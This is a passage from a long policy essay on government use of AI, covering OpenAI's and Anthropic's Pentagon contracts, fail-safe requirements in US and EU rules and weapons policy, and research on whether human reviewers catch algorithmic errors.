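OpenAI said its agreement had red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and claimed it offered better guarantees than Anthropic's original contract. In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". Each company had a commercial reason to disparage the other's terms, so the contract's wording is better evidence than either company's claims, but OpenAI has disclosed only parts of it.

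According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's agreement with the Department of Defense starts by allowing the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The amendment of 2 March adds that, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and lists three laws as examples, including the Fourth Amendment. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) quotes a further sentence, which states the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through purchased personal data.

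The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" might add legal support to the ban, so the department could not use the system for domestic surveillance even where the law would allow it. Or it might limit the ban to what those laws already forbid, in which case the ban adds almost nothing to them. Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure favours the second reading, because its limits are defined by laws and policies that the Pentagon interprets. If she is right, the department could decide that buying location data isn't a search, as agencies have long maintained, and conclude that analysing the data is consistent with the Fourth Amendment.

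The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave another loophole. Agencies that collect data in bulk for foreign intelligence generally describe their collection of Americans' data as incidental. Laperruque gives the example of the Muslim prayer app whose location data the military bought. If only 1% of its 98 million users were American, the military would hold records on nearly a million Americans and could still say it hadn't deliberately tracked any of them. A definition of surveillance that included foreseeable incidental collection would close this loophole, but OpenAI has not published one.

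The meaning of "surveillance" is disputed. The government has long argued that it means collecting information, not searching information the government already holds. An analyst who asked a model to profile Americans in an existing database might therefore not be conducting surveillance as the Pentagon uses the term. The amendment makes that argument harder to sustain because it covers the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement. This improves on the law, which has no clear rule for such data, but the amendment's word "deliberate" may undo the improvement.

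OpenAI maintains that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. The anonymous writers on Astral Codex Ten doubt this, because the opening permission for "all lawful purposes" does not specify a date, and a contract that refers to the law usually means the law at the time of use. They are not lawyers, but they consulted an unnamed expert in national security law, who agreed with them. The full contract might settle the question.

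The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction because those agencies do much of the bulk collection. But he asks whether they could get another part of the department to run a task for them, as San Francisco police did when they asked neighbouring forces for face searches.

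OpenAI relies on more than the contract's wording. It says that it keeps control of a "safety stack", which includes software that can detect and block forbidden uses. It also says that the models run only in the cloud and that cleared OpenAI staff are involved. These safeguards may well protect better than the wording, because software can stop a use as it happens. Anthropic's contract had clearer prohibitions but gave the company no comparable view of what the department was doing. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, but the anonymous writers object that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do.

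If OpenAI's safety stack blocks a use that the Pentagon considers lawful, the published terms don't specify whether the block or the deal's permission for all lawful purposes takes precedence. Hegseth's memo suggests the Pentagon would want the permission to take precedence. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate the safety stack.

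### Why disputes come after the use

If OpenAI and the Pentagon disagree about whether a use is lawful, the Pentagon decides first, because it is using the system. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (the government's main rulebook for purchases) and the Contract Disputes Act govern ordinary federal contracts, and they give the vendor only a slow way to object. Tillipman explains that a contractor in a dispute must usually keep performing and seek relief later, normally in money. If a vendor learned that a unit was using its model to profile protesters, it might win compensation a year or two later, after the unit had finished the profiles, and the protesters would get nothing from the claim.

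The military appears to get much of its AI through "other transactions", agreements that Congress allows outside the usual procurement rules so that the department can work with companies that avoid its paperwork. Anthropic's 2025 award, worth up to $200 million, was one. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to these agreements, so the parties have only the remedies they write into them. A vendor with enough bargaining power could benefit by negotiating a right to suspend the service during a dispute or to have an arbitrator decide within days. A vendor that negotiated no remedies would be worse off than under an ordinary contract. OpenAI has not said which kind of agreement it signed.

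The military also gets many models through a company other than the developer. The Pentagon, for example, has used Claude through a system made by Palantir. The developer's limits on use may then be in its contract with Palantir, while the government's promises may be in a different contract that the developer can't enforce.

A vendor can sometimes end the contract, but this doesn't undo past uses and may not be possible in wartime. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders in the Iran campaign depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used government powers to keep it if Anthropic had told them to stop using it.

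Vendors also take a risk when they ask how the military uses their models. In January 2026 an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use, but Michael's memo still listed the question among the reasons for the designation. Vendors are among the few outsiders who might notice the military misusing a model, and this episode might discourage cautious ones from asking.

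### The argument over who decides

The government's case for the term depends on three premises.

1. Elected leaders, and officials who answer to them, should decide how the military uses its tools.
2. A vendor that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. The military can't rely on a product whose maker might alter or withhold it because of a disagreement.

Vendors should accept any lawful use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor that supplies something essential and keeps control over its lawful military uses.

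Few people on either side dispute that elected officials should decide how the government uses AI. That principle supports contracts allowing any lawful use less than it seems to, because Congress is elected too, and these contracts let the executive branch decide alone on uses Congress hasn't yet addressed. Hegseth, who wrote the term into policy, was appointed rather than elected.

The second premise depends on whether the Pentagon can buy a similar model elsewhere. If it can, a vendor's refusal limits the use of one product without limiting policy. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. But Anthropic was the first company with an advanced general-purpose model on the classified networks, and at that moment a refusal could have delayed an operation. Michael also said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to one of their red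 lines if the department called them for permission in real time. If that is accurate, the offer comes much closer to a veto than a fixed prohibition does, because a commander would need a company's consent during an operation.

The third premise is partly right. Nobody can fully predict how a large model will behave, and Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a D.C. Circuit judge called Claude a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. The worry would remain even if the vendor signed the term, and it is a reason to test every vendor's models before each update, as the Pentagon and its contractors already do with Claude.

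Vendors that want limits, and the critics who support them, argue from different premises.

1. The law has not caught up with what AI can do.
2. An "any lawful use" term obliges a vendor to help with whatever the law has failed to forbid.
3. A supplier may refuse to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong or unsafe, and the government may not punish it for explaining why.

Therefore the government should respect the limits or buy from someone else. The first premise is true of purchased data, but less so than in February, because the June ruling in *Chatrie* may eventually restrict purchases of location data. The law is catching up, but the Court decided *Chatrie* eight years after *Carpenter*, and AI companies release new models every few months.

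The second premise follows from the wording of the term. The courts disagree about the third, and part of it remains unresolved after Lin's ruling. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic, welcomed the ruling. But Guariglia (2026) notes in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

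The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Lin held that the department may choose any vendor it likes. Their real disagreement is over whether the government may also exclude a company that refuses its terms from other firms' defence work.

### Why neither side's contract is enough

A third group thinks contracts are the wrong place to decide how governments may use AI. Tillipman argues that procurement was not designed to decide questions about domestic surveillance or lethal targeting, and that Congress and the courts should answer them. Laperruque similarly wants these questions settled through public debate rather than private negotiation.

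Their argument applies as much to the restrictive contract as to the permissive one. A vendor can give up its limits in the next negotiation, as Anthropic had already done with most of its own before it refused to go further. OpenAI's terms changed within days because users and employees were angry, and they could change back when people lose interest. A vendor also has no mandate from the public. People who were pleased that a company refused to help with surveillance might feel differently about one that refused to help defend an ally.

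Competition weakens a vendor's limits further. Altman predicted that at least one rival would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". If he is right, a company that insists on limits loses the business without preventing the use. A statute, by contrast, would bind the department whichever model it bought. It could also give the people affected a right to sue, which no vendor's contract has given them.

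Congress has had years to require warrants for purchased data and hasn't done so, and a new statute might authorise what critics want it to forbid. Until Congress acts, a vendor's limits are better than none for the people they protect. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made such limits expensive to insist on, and unless the full court overturns it, fewer vendors are likely to try.

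## What a fail-safe is and what the rules require

The Anthropic dispute showed that a vendor has little power to stop an AI system once a government is running it, so the agency has to stop the system itself, by hand or with a fail-safe. The rules vary a lot in whether they require either method.

A fail-safe also helps accountability, because someone has to decide in advance what the system should do when it fails, and a court or auditor can later ask who decided and why.

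### Brakes that need pressure to stay off

George Westinghouse's first air brake for trains, from 1869, applied the brakes by sending compressed air from the locomotive down a pipe to each car. If a hose burst, the air escaped and the driver had no brakes. A few years later Westinghouse reversed the design. The pipe stayed full of compressed air while the train ran, and each car carried its own tank. When the pressure in the pipe fell, a valve on each car released air from the tank and applied the brakes. The driver could lower the pressure on purpose, but a burst hose or a broken coupling also lowered it, so the train stopped even if nobody noticed the fault.

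The design treats a stopped train as the safe state, which is usually right. But passengers on a burning train in a tunnel are safer if it keeps moving. On some lines with long tunnels, drivers can delay a passenger's emergency brake until the train is in the open.

In computer security, a related principle is "fail-safe defaults", which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included among their design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It means that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. They reasoned that an error in a list of permitted users will probably lock out a legitimate user, who complains, while an error in a list of banned users may let an intruder in without anyone noticing.

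This reasoning works badly in a welfare office, because a claimant whose payments stop by mistake might lose a home, while the user in Saltzer and Schroeder's example mostly loses time. The reasoning would treat refusing payment as the safer error, since a claimant who is wrongly refused will complain and one who gets too much probably won't.

### Four ways to catch the same fault

Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends whose payments to stop. A payroll company mistakenly reports every salary twice, so thousands of claimants appear to earn double.

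A fail-safe might hold back all recommendations when reported incomes jump for that many people at once, while continuing to pay everyone. It would work at any hour, but only if the designers had anticipated this kind of fault. An override depends on a caseworker noticing that one claimant has two identical salaries and rejecting that recommendation. The other recommendations stand until somebody looks at them. An official with stop authority could suspend the whole system, but would first have to learn that the error was widespread. An appeal starts only after a claimant has received a letter, which may be after the rent is due.

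An agency needs both a fail-safe and an appeals process for errors that the fail-safe's designers didn't foresee.

### Stopping or continuing 10,000 payments

A safe state is harder to choose for a benefits system than for a train. Suppose an agency's software flags 10,000 recipients as no longer entitled to a benefit worth 1,000 a month. It is wrong about 20% of them, and staff need two months to review all the cases.

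If the agency stops every flagged payment until the review is finished, it withholds 4 million from 2,000 people who are entitled to the money. If it keeps paying, it pays 16 million to 8,000 people who aren't. The second amount is four times the first, but the losses are of different kinds. The agency can recover some of the 16 million. It can also repay the 4 million, but that doesn't undo an eviction that happened while the payments were stopped.

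The choice depends on three quantities:

- *p*, the share of flags that are wrong;
- *r*, the share of overpayments that the agency eventually recovers, after the cost of recovering them;
- *h*, the harm of withholding one unit of money from someone entitled to it, compared with the public losing one unit.

Stopping does more harm than continuing when *h* is greater than (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*) / *p*. The size of the benefit and the length of the review do not affect this threshold because they change both totals in the same proportion. The table shows the value of *h* above which the agency should keep paying.

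| Share of flags that are wrong | Agency recovers nothing | Agency recovers half | Agency recovers three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 9.5 | 4.75 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the example, if the agency can recover half of what it overpays, it should keep paying as long as missing a payment hurts an entitled claimant more than twice as much as losing the same sum hurts the public. That seems likely for someone who relies on the benefit to pay rent, but not for someone who also has a comfortable pension. The length of the review can matter after all if a second missed payment does more damage than the first.

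The agency may not know *p* when it has to choose, but it can estimate it quickly. Staff who review 10,000 cases in two months get through roughly 240 each working day, so on the first day they could check a random 200 and estimate the error rate to within about six percentage points. An agency that stops all the payments before doing this accepts a risk that it could have measured.

American constitutional law sets the default for some benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare, because the recipient may have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The Court weighed the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government, which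 are roughly the quantities in the example. An agency whose software stops payments as soon as it flags a case might therefore violate the Constitution for one benefit but not another.

### A face match in the street

If a face-scanning app returns no name because the photograph is poor or the match is weak, that result is safe only if the officer treats it as no information. An officer who gets no result might let the person go, ask for documents, or hold the person until another check comes back. The software would be in its safe state in all three cases, even though the person would be in custody in the third.

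The Fourth Amendment's default is release, since an officer who has no legal grounds to hold someone must let them go. The law has always accepted the risk that a wanted suspect who walks away may be hard to find again. It is harder to say whether a match counts as grounds for an arrest, as the North Dakota police allegedly assumed when they had Lipps arrested. If it does, the most dangerous failure is a strong but mistaken match, and a fail-safe that reacts only to weak matches won't prevent it.

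### A weapon that loses its target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, has the most specific text on what a machine should do when it can't carry out its instructions. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to complete an attack within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". This is close to the train brake, because the weapon has to stop or ask even if no one has noticed the problem.

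It is harder to decide when a weapon has gone beyond what its commander intended. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, so the formation the commander chose no longer exists. The drones could break off or hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to it. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, but does not settle whether scattered tanks still count as that group.

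Militaries want autonomy partly so that a weapon can keep working after it loses contact with its operator, for example because of radio jamming. Ukrainian drones that struck Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight paths without a signal. A weapon that has lost its signal can't get operator input, so if it can't determine whether it is still within its limits, its only option under the directive is to end the attack. An enemy who knew this could try to trigger the safe state.

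Holding fire is not always the safe state. If a software fault stops a ship's defences while missiles are approaching, the crew may die. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never attacking.

### How OMB moved the word "practicable"

The American civilian rule on fail-safes is one sentence in M-25-21. OMB requires high-impact AI to have "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". OMB copied the first phrase from the memo that M-25-21 replaced, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. In M-24-10, the duty applied "when immediate human intervention is not practicable".

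The 2024 rules applied the word "practicable" to human intervention. If nobody could step in fast enough, the agency had to have a fail-safe, however inconvenient. The 2025 rules apply the word to the fail-safe itself, so an agency that finds one impracticable doesn't have to have it.

OMB's new sentence applies the duty to more systems, though it also makes the duty easier to avoid for each one. The 2024 duty didn't apply where a person could intervene at once, so it probably didn't cover a face-scanning app whose user can ignore the result. The 2025 duty covers all high-impact AI, including that app.

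The words "existing agency practices" could weaken the fail-safe requirement further. An agency that has never built fail-safes might argue that adding one would be inconsistent with its practices. OMB may have meant only that a fail-safe should fit an agency's normal safety procedures, but it didn't define "existing agency practices" or "fail-safe".

An agency needs a waiver to skip testing and must send its reasons to OMB, but it needs no waiver to omit a fail-safe it decides isn't practicable, because the requirement as written allows that. The agency may have to report the missing fail-safe in its inventory entry, as ICE did for Mobile Fortify, but M-25-21 does not require a risk assessment to justify the omission.

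Other safeguards around the fail-safe changed. The 2024 memo required agencies to identify decisions that AI must not make without additional human oversight, and to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denied benefit. Neither duty is among M-25-21's minimum practices. OMB kept a right to human review and appeal "when appropriate", but people who don't know that AI was involved may not know what to challenge. The 2024 memo also required agencies to offer human reconsideration only "where practicable", although an agency that couldn't offer an appeal had to create some other form of human oversight.

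OMB still requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices or whose risks they can't properly reduce. But this duty falls on "the agency", and the minimum practices don't name an official who can switch a system off. A detective who noticed a run of false matches could report them, but might not know who had the power to suspend the software.

### The stop button in the AI Act

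European lawmakers relied more on people than on automatic safeguards. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can reject or reverse an output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define that state, so a provider of the benefits software could presumably choose either to continue the payments or to freeze them when the system stops.

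Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes closer to naming a person with stop authority than anything in M-25-21. The organisation must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious enough risk. The Act requires a stop function, but Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans only as one way a provider may make a system robust.

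Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes most face searches on camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each checked and confirmed it. A rule like this might have helped Lipps, if the two reviewers had looked at more than the same two photographs.

But the two-person check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate there. A false match is most likely to lead to someone's detention in these fields. A police chief can't invoke the exception alone, because it has to rest on a law, which a parliament can debate and a court can examine. The check may not cover phone apps like Mobile Fortify either, since they may not count as remote identification.

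National regulators will enforce Article 14 from December 2027, when it and the other high-risk duties start to apply. They can order a provider to fix or withdraw a system, but each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public authorities.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's best-known rule on autonomous weapons is much vaguer than its rule on ending an attack. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) listed the phrase among the ambiguities that the 2023 directive kept from the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association criticised the Pentagon for again failing to clarify it. According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement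 depends on the setting.

The argument for flexibility has some force, because a person can reasonably approve each strike on a vehicle in a town but can't approve each shot against a volley of incoming missiles. But the same officials who want a weapon largely decide what level of human judgment is appropriate for it. The directive does, however, require two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. They must verify, among other things, that trained operators have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions off.

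Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive weapons supervised by an operator don't need this review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in urgent cases. The directive also doesn't cover cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons. It therefore probably doesn't apply to a stand-alone tool that finds and ranks possible targets for analysts, even if a strike follows within minutes.

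An operator's power to stop a weapon can also depend on policy rather than design. Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets on its own, but the defence company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to decide whether to attack. If a military changed its procedures, the same drone might attack without the operator's decision. The directive guards against this by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon in ways that require senior approval unless they have that approval.

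In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the wording discussed here is from the 2023 text.

The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | Automatic fail-safe | Power to stop | Who checks | If the body falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (rescinded) | Compulsory if nobody can intervene at once | Agency decides where AI can't act without more oversight | An office in the agency that did not develop the system | Agency must stop using the AI |
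| M-25-21 | Compulsory "when practicable" | Human intervention "suitable" for the use | A reviewer in the agency who did not develop the system | Agency must stop using the AI |
| AI Act | Optional | Stop function compulsory | National regulators | Regulator can order correction or withdrawal |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapon must end the attack or ask the operator | Operators need clear procedures for switching off | Senior Pentagon officials, for some weapons | Officials can refuse approval |

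Only the AI Act assigns checking to a body outside the executive's chain of command. The weapons directive is the only one of the rules that describes in any detail what the machine should do.

### Buying first and deciding later

Engineers can design a fail-safe only for failures that somebody has thought of, and some Pentagon teams seem not to have considered how their systems could fail. GAO's October 2026 audit found that four of the ten teams had not identified any risks in operating their systems, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so these teams may have identified risks since then.

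The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI require the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A working council on responsible AI was supposed to help put such principles into practice, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that officials from four parts of the department faced problems during that time that they thought working together would have helped solve. The council still had no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. By April 2026 the department had yet to finish 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

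The way the Pentagon organises this work may also discourage anyone from stopping a system. GAO reports that the Pentagon's responsible AI division was supposed to speed up adoption by building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, and by streamlining policy barriers. Testing can help adoption, because soldiers are more likely to use a tool that works. But if the division had to approve a shutdown, it would be working against that goal. In August 2025 the department also moved the division's parent office further from the top, so it now reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary.

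These findings support the argument that agencies buy AI before they decide who may stop it. An agency can cheaply ask for a stop function and a defined safe state while vendors are competing for a contract. After awarding it, the agency may have to pay for changes to a product it doesn't control. According to one Air Force response to GAO's survey, companies' proprietary models provided too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Similarly, on the civilian side, ICE ran Mobile Fortify for months without a fail-safe, on models it did not own. Agencies may also be slow to learn from such purchases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that four agencies buying AI had no policy requiring them to collect lessons learned.

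The evidence has limits besides GAO's small sample. A project without requirements that match the tenets may still have an off switch, especially if it is a weapon subject to Directive 3000.09. Nine of the ten parts of the military that GAO surveyed had also set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so. None of this shows who could switch off a particular system, which a commander would need to know when it failed.

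### The case against a general mandate

OMB cautions in a footnote to its fail-safe sentence that a safety mechanism using AI may have to act at once to prevent harm, and that waiting for a person to approve it would defeat its purpose. For example, a system that detects a chemical leak in a government laboratory should close the valves before it calls a supervisor. This is a good argument against requiring human approval for every action, but not against fail-safes, because closing the valves automatically is itself a fail-safe. Even for such mechanisms, OMB requires agencies to work out appropriate oversight and accountability.

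Stopping a system can also do harm. If a hospital's monitoring software shuts down whenever its readings look odd, it may do so just as a patient deteriorates, since very sick patients have odd readings. A fail-safe that trips too often is also dangerous because staff learn to ignore it or turn it off. A law that required every system to shut down on a fault would therefore be a mistake. So would a law that required every benefit payment to continue, since that would be expensive if the flags were nearly always right and the agency could recover little of the money.

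These objections are much weaker against a rule that makes each agency choose and record its own safe state than against one that sets a single safe state for everybody. Even for weapons, a rule can go further than requiring a written choice. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input, but leaves the military to set the limits of each attack. Paperwork would also burden a small agency with dozens of systems, but a welfare office could fit what matters on one page, including how long payments continue after a flag, which official chose that period, and whom a caseworker should call to have the software suspended.

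## Whether a human reviewer can stop a wrong decision

A welfare office can write down exactly whom a caseworker should call to have its software suspended, but this achieves little if no caseworker notices that the software's flags are wrong. Most rules on government AI rely on a person to catch the software's errors before its output takes effect.

Human review often also affects which rules apply, since rules written for automated decisions may not cover a decision made by a human. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, distinguishes between data-protection law requiring human review and that review helping to determine whether a decision counts as automated. An agency therefore has a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the reviewer never corrects anything. In the US, DHS similarly kept tools off its high-impact list because officers check the output.

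### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A separate directive sets similar limits for the police. Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Governments mostly rely on the last exception, which requires the law to include suitable safeguards.

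Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that excludes a case where software recommends stopping a benefit and a clerk clicks "approve" without opening the file, because a human took part. European regulators have long rejected that reading and insist that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. But a claimant would have to show how little the clerk did, and the evidence is in the agency's own logs.

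The EU Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that, on this argument, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation of the decision because it hadn't made one, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

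The EU court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm Bristows' commentary *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so the article applies even if nobody invokes it.

The reasoning probably covers a welfare office that receives risk scores from a contractor, and perhaps one that calculates them itself. Whether officials draw strongly on a score is a question of fact, so an agency can't settle it by stating that a human has the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines such a statement in a public register of government algorithms, where the entry for Avola, a tool that supports benefits decisions, says that caseworkers decide. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers who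 believe Avola simply applies the law may see no reason to question it.

### Meaningful involvement in British law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules still cover a decision that a clerk approves without looking at it. Anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

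The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data regulator, thinks this was already the law. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO looks for a person who can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Organisations have not applied this idea consistently, according to the ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (May 2026).

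The Act is clearer than Article 22 about what counts as human involvement, but it allows more decisions to be made without it. A public body used to need one of the three exceptions before it could fully automate a significant decision. Now it generally needs a similar justification only if it uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Otherwise it can automate the decision if it tells people about it and lets them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026).

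If a human is meaningfully involved in a decision, the Act does not require the agency to give the claimant any of those four safeguards. That is fair if the human really considered the case. But with Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations that define which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. The minister could use this power to set a minimum standard of review or to declare a quick glance sufficient.

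The intelligence services have a much weaker test, under which a decision is entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision seems not to count as entirely automated if an analyst has a "reject" button, even if nobody ever presses it. The police have the stricter test, but they can withhold the safeguards to protect an investigation or public security, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

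### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that human reviewers don't reliably catch errors, which makes it more serious that their presence exempts decisions from the rules. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

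Green first argues that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. They tend to accept a tool's bad advice and reject its good advice. London police, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining how a tool works can make matters worse by increasing people's trust in it even when it is wrong.

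Green also claims that oversight policies legitimise faulty tools. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that courts have no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and that if it may, a judge's discretion doesn't make an unreliable score reliable.

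In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system falsely matched his face. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors should have answered for the decision to use it. Bovens considers it usually unfair for one member of an organisation to answer for all of it, as happened here, although the detective also made a serious mistake.

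The claim about legitimising tools is more secure, because agencies do defend their software by pointing to the reviewer, whether or not the reviewer is any good. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is probably too broad. Green cites a study of a child-welfare tool in Pennsylvania in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors, and later experiments with working professionals have had more mixed results.

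### Experiments with professionals

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. The 31 in the control group worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 also saw answers from a simulated chatbot, and the researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

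The best chatbots raised the caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But on the 35 questions where some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers got 38% right when working alone and about 18% when they saw the wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds. The caseworkers also rejected good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04.

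These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims. The researchers chose difficult questions and asked participants not to look anything up, so a caseworker with a manual and a colleague nearby might catch more errors. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, although the researchers suspect that this level of inattention resembles ordinary working conditions.

The direction of the error may also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers also saw which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair mark. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too generous. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an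 AI system had given the mark.

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair one if it was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.59 points if it was labelled as AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated effect of the AI label was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The teachers still made substantial corrections to the harsh marks, since leaving them unchanged would have put them 3 points away. But if benefits staff behave in the same way, they would be most likely to miss the errors that hurt claimants.

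Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated, and they were equally likely to follow either. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's own account of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The Commission had proposed the AI Act, which relies heavily on such oversight.

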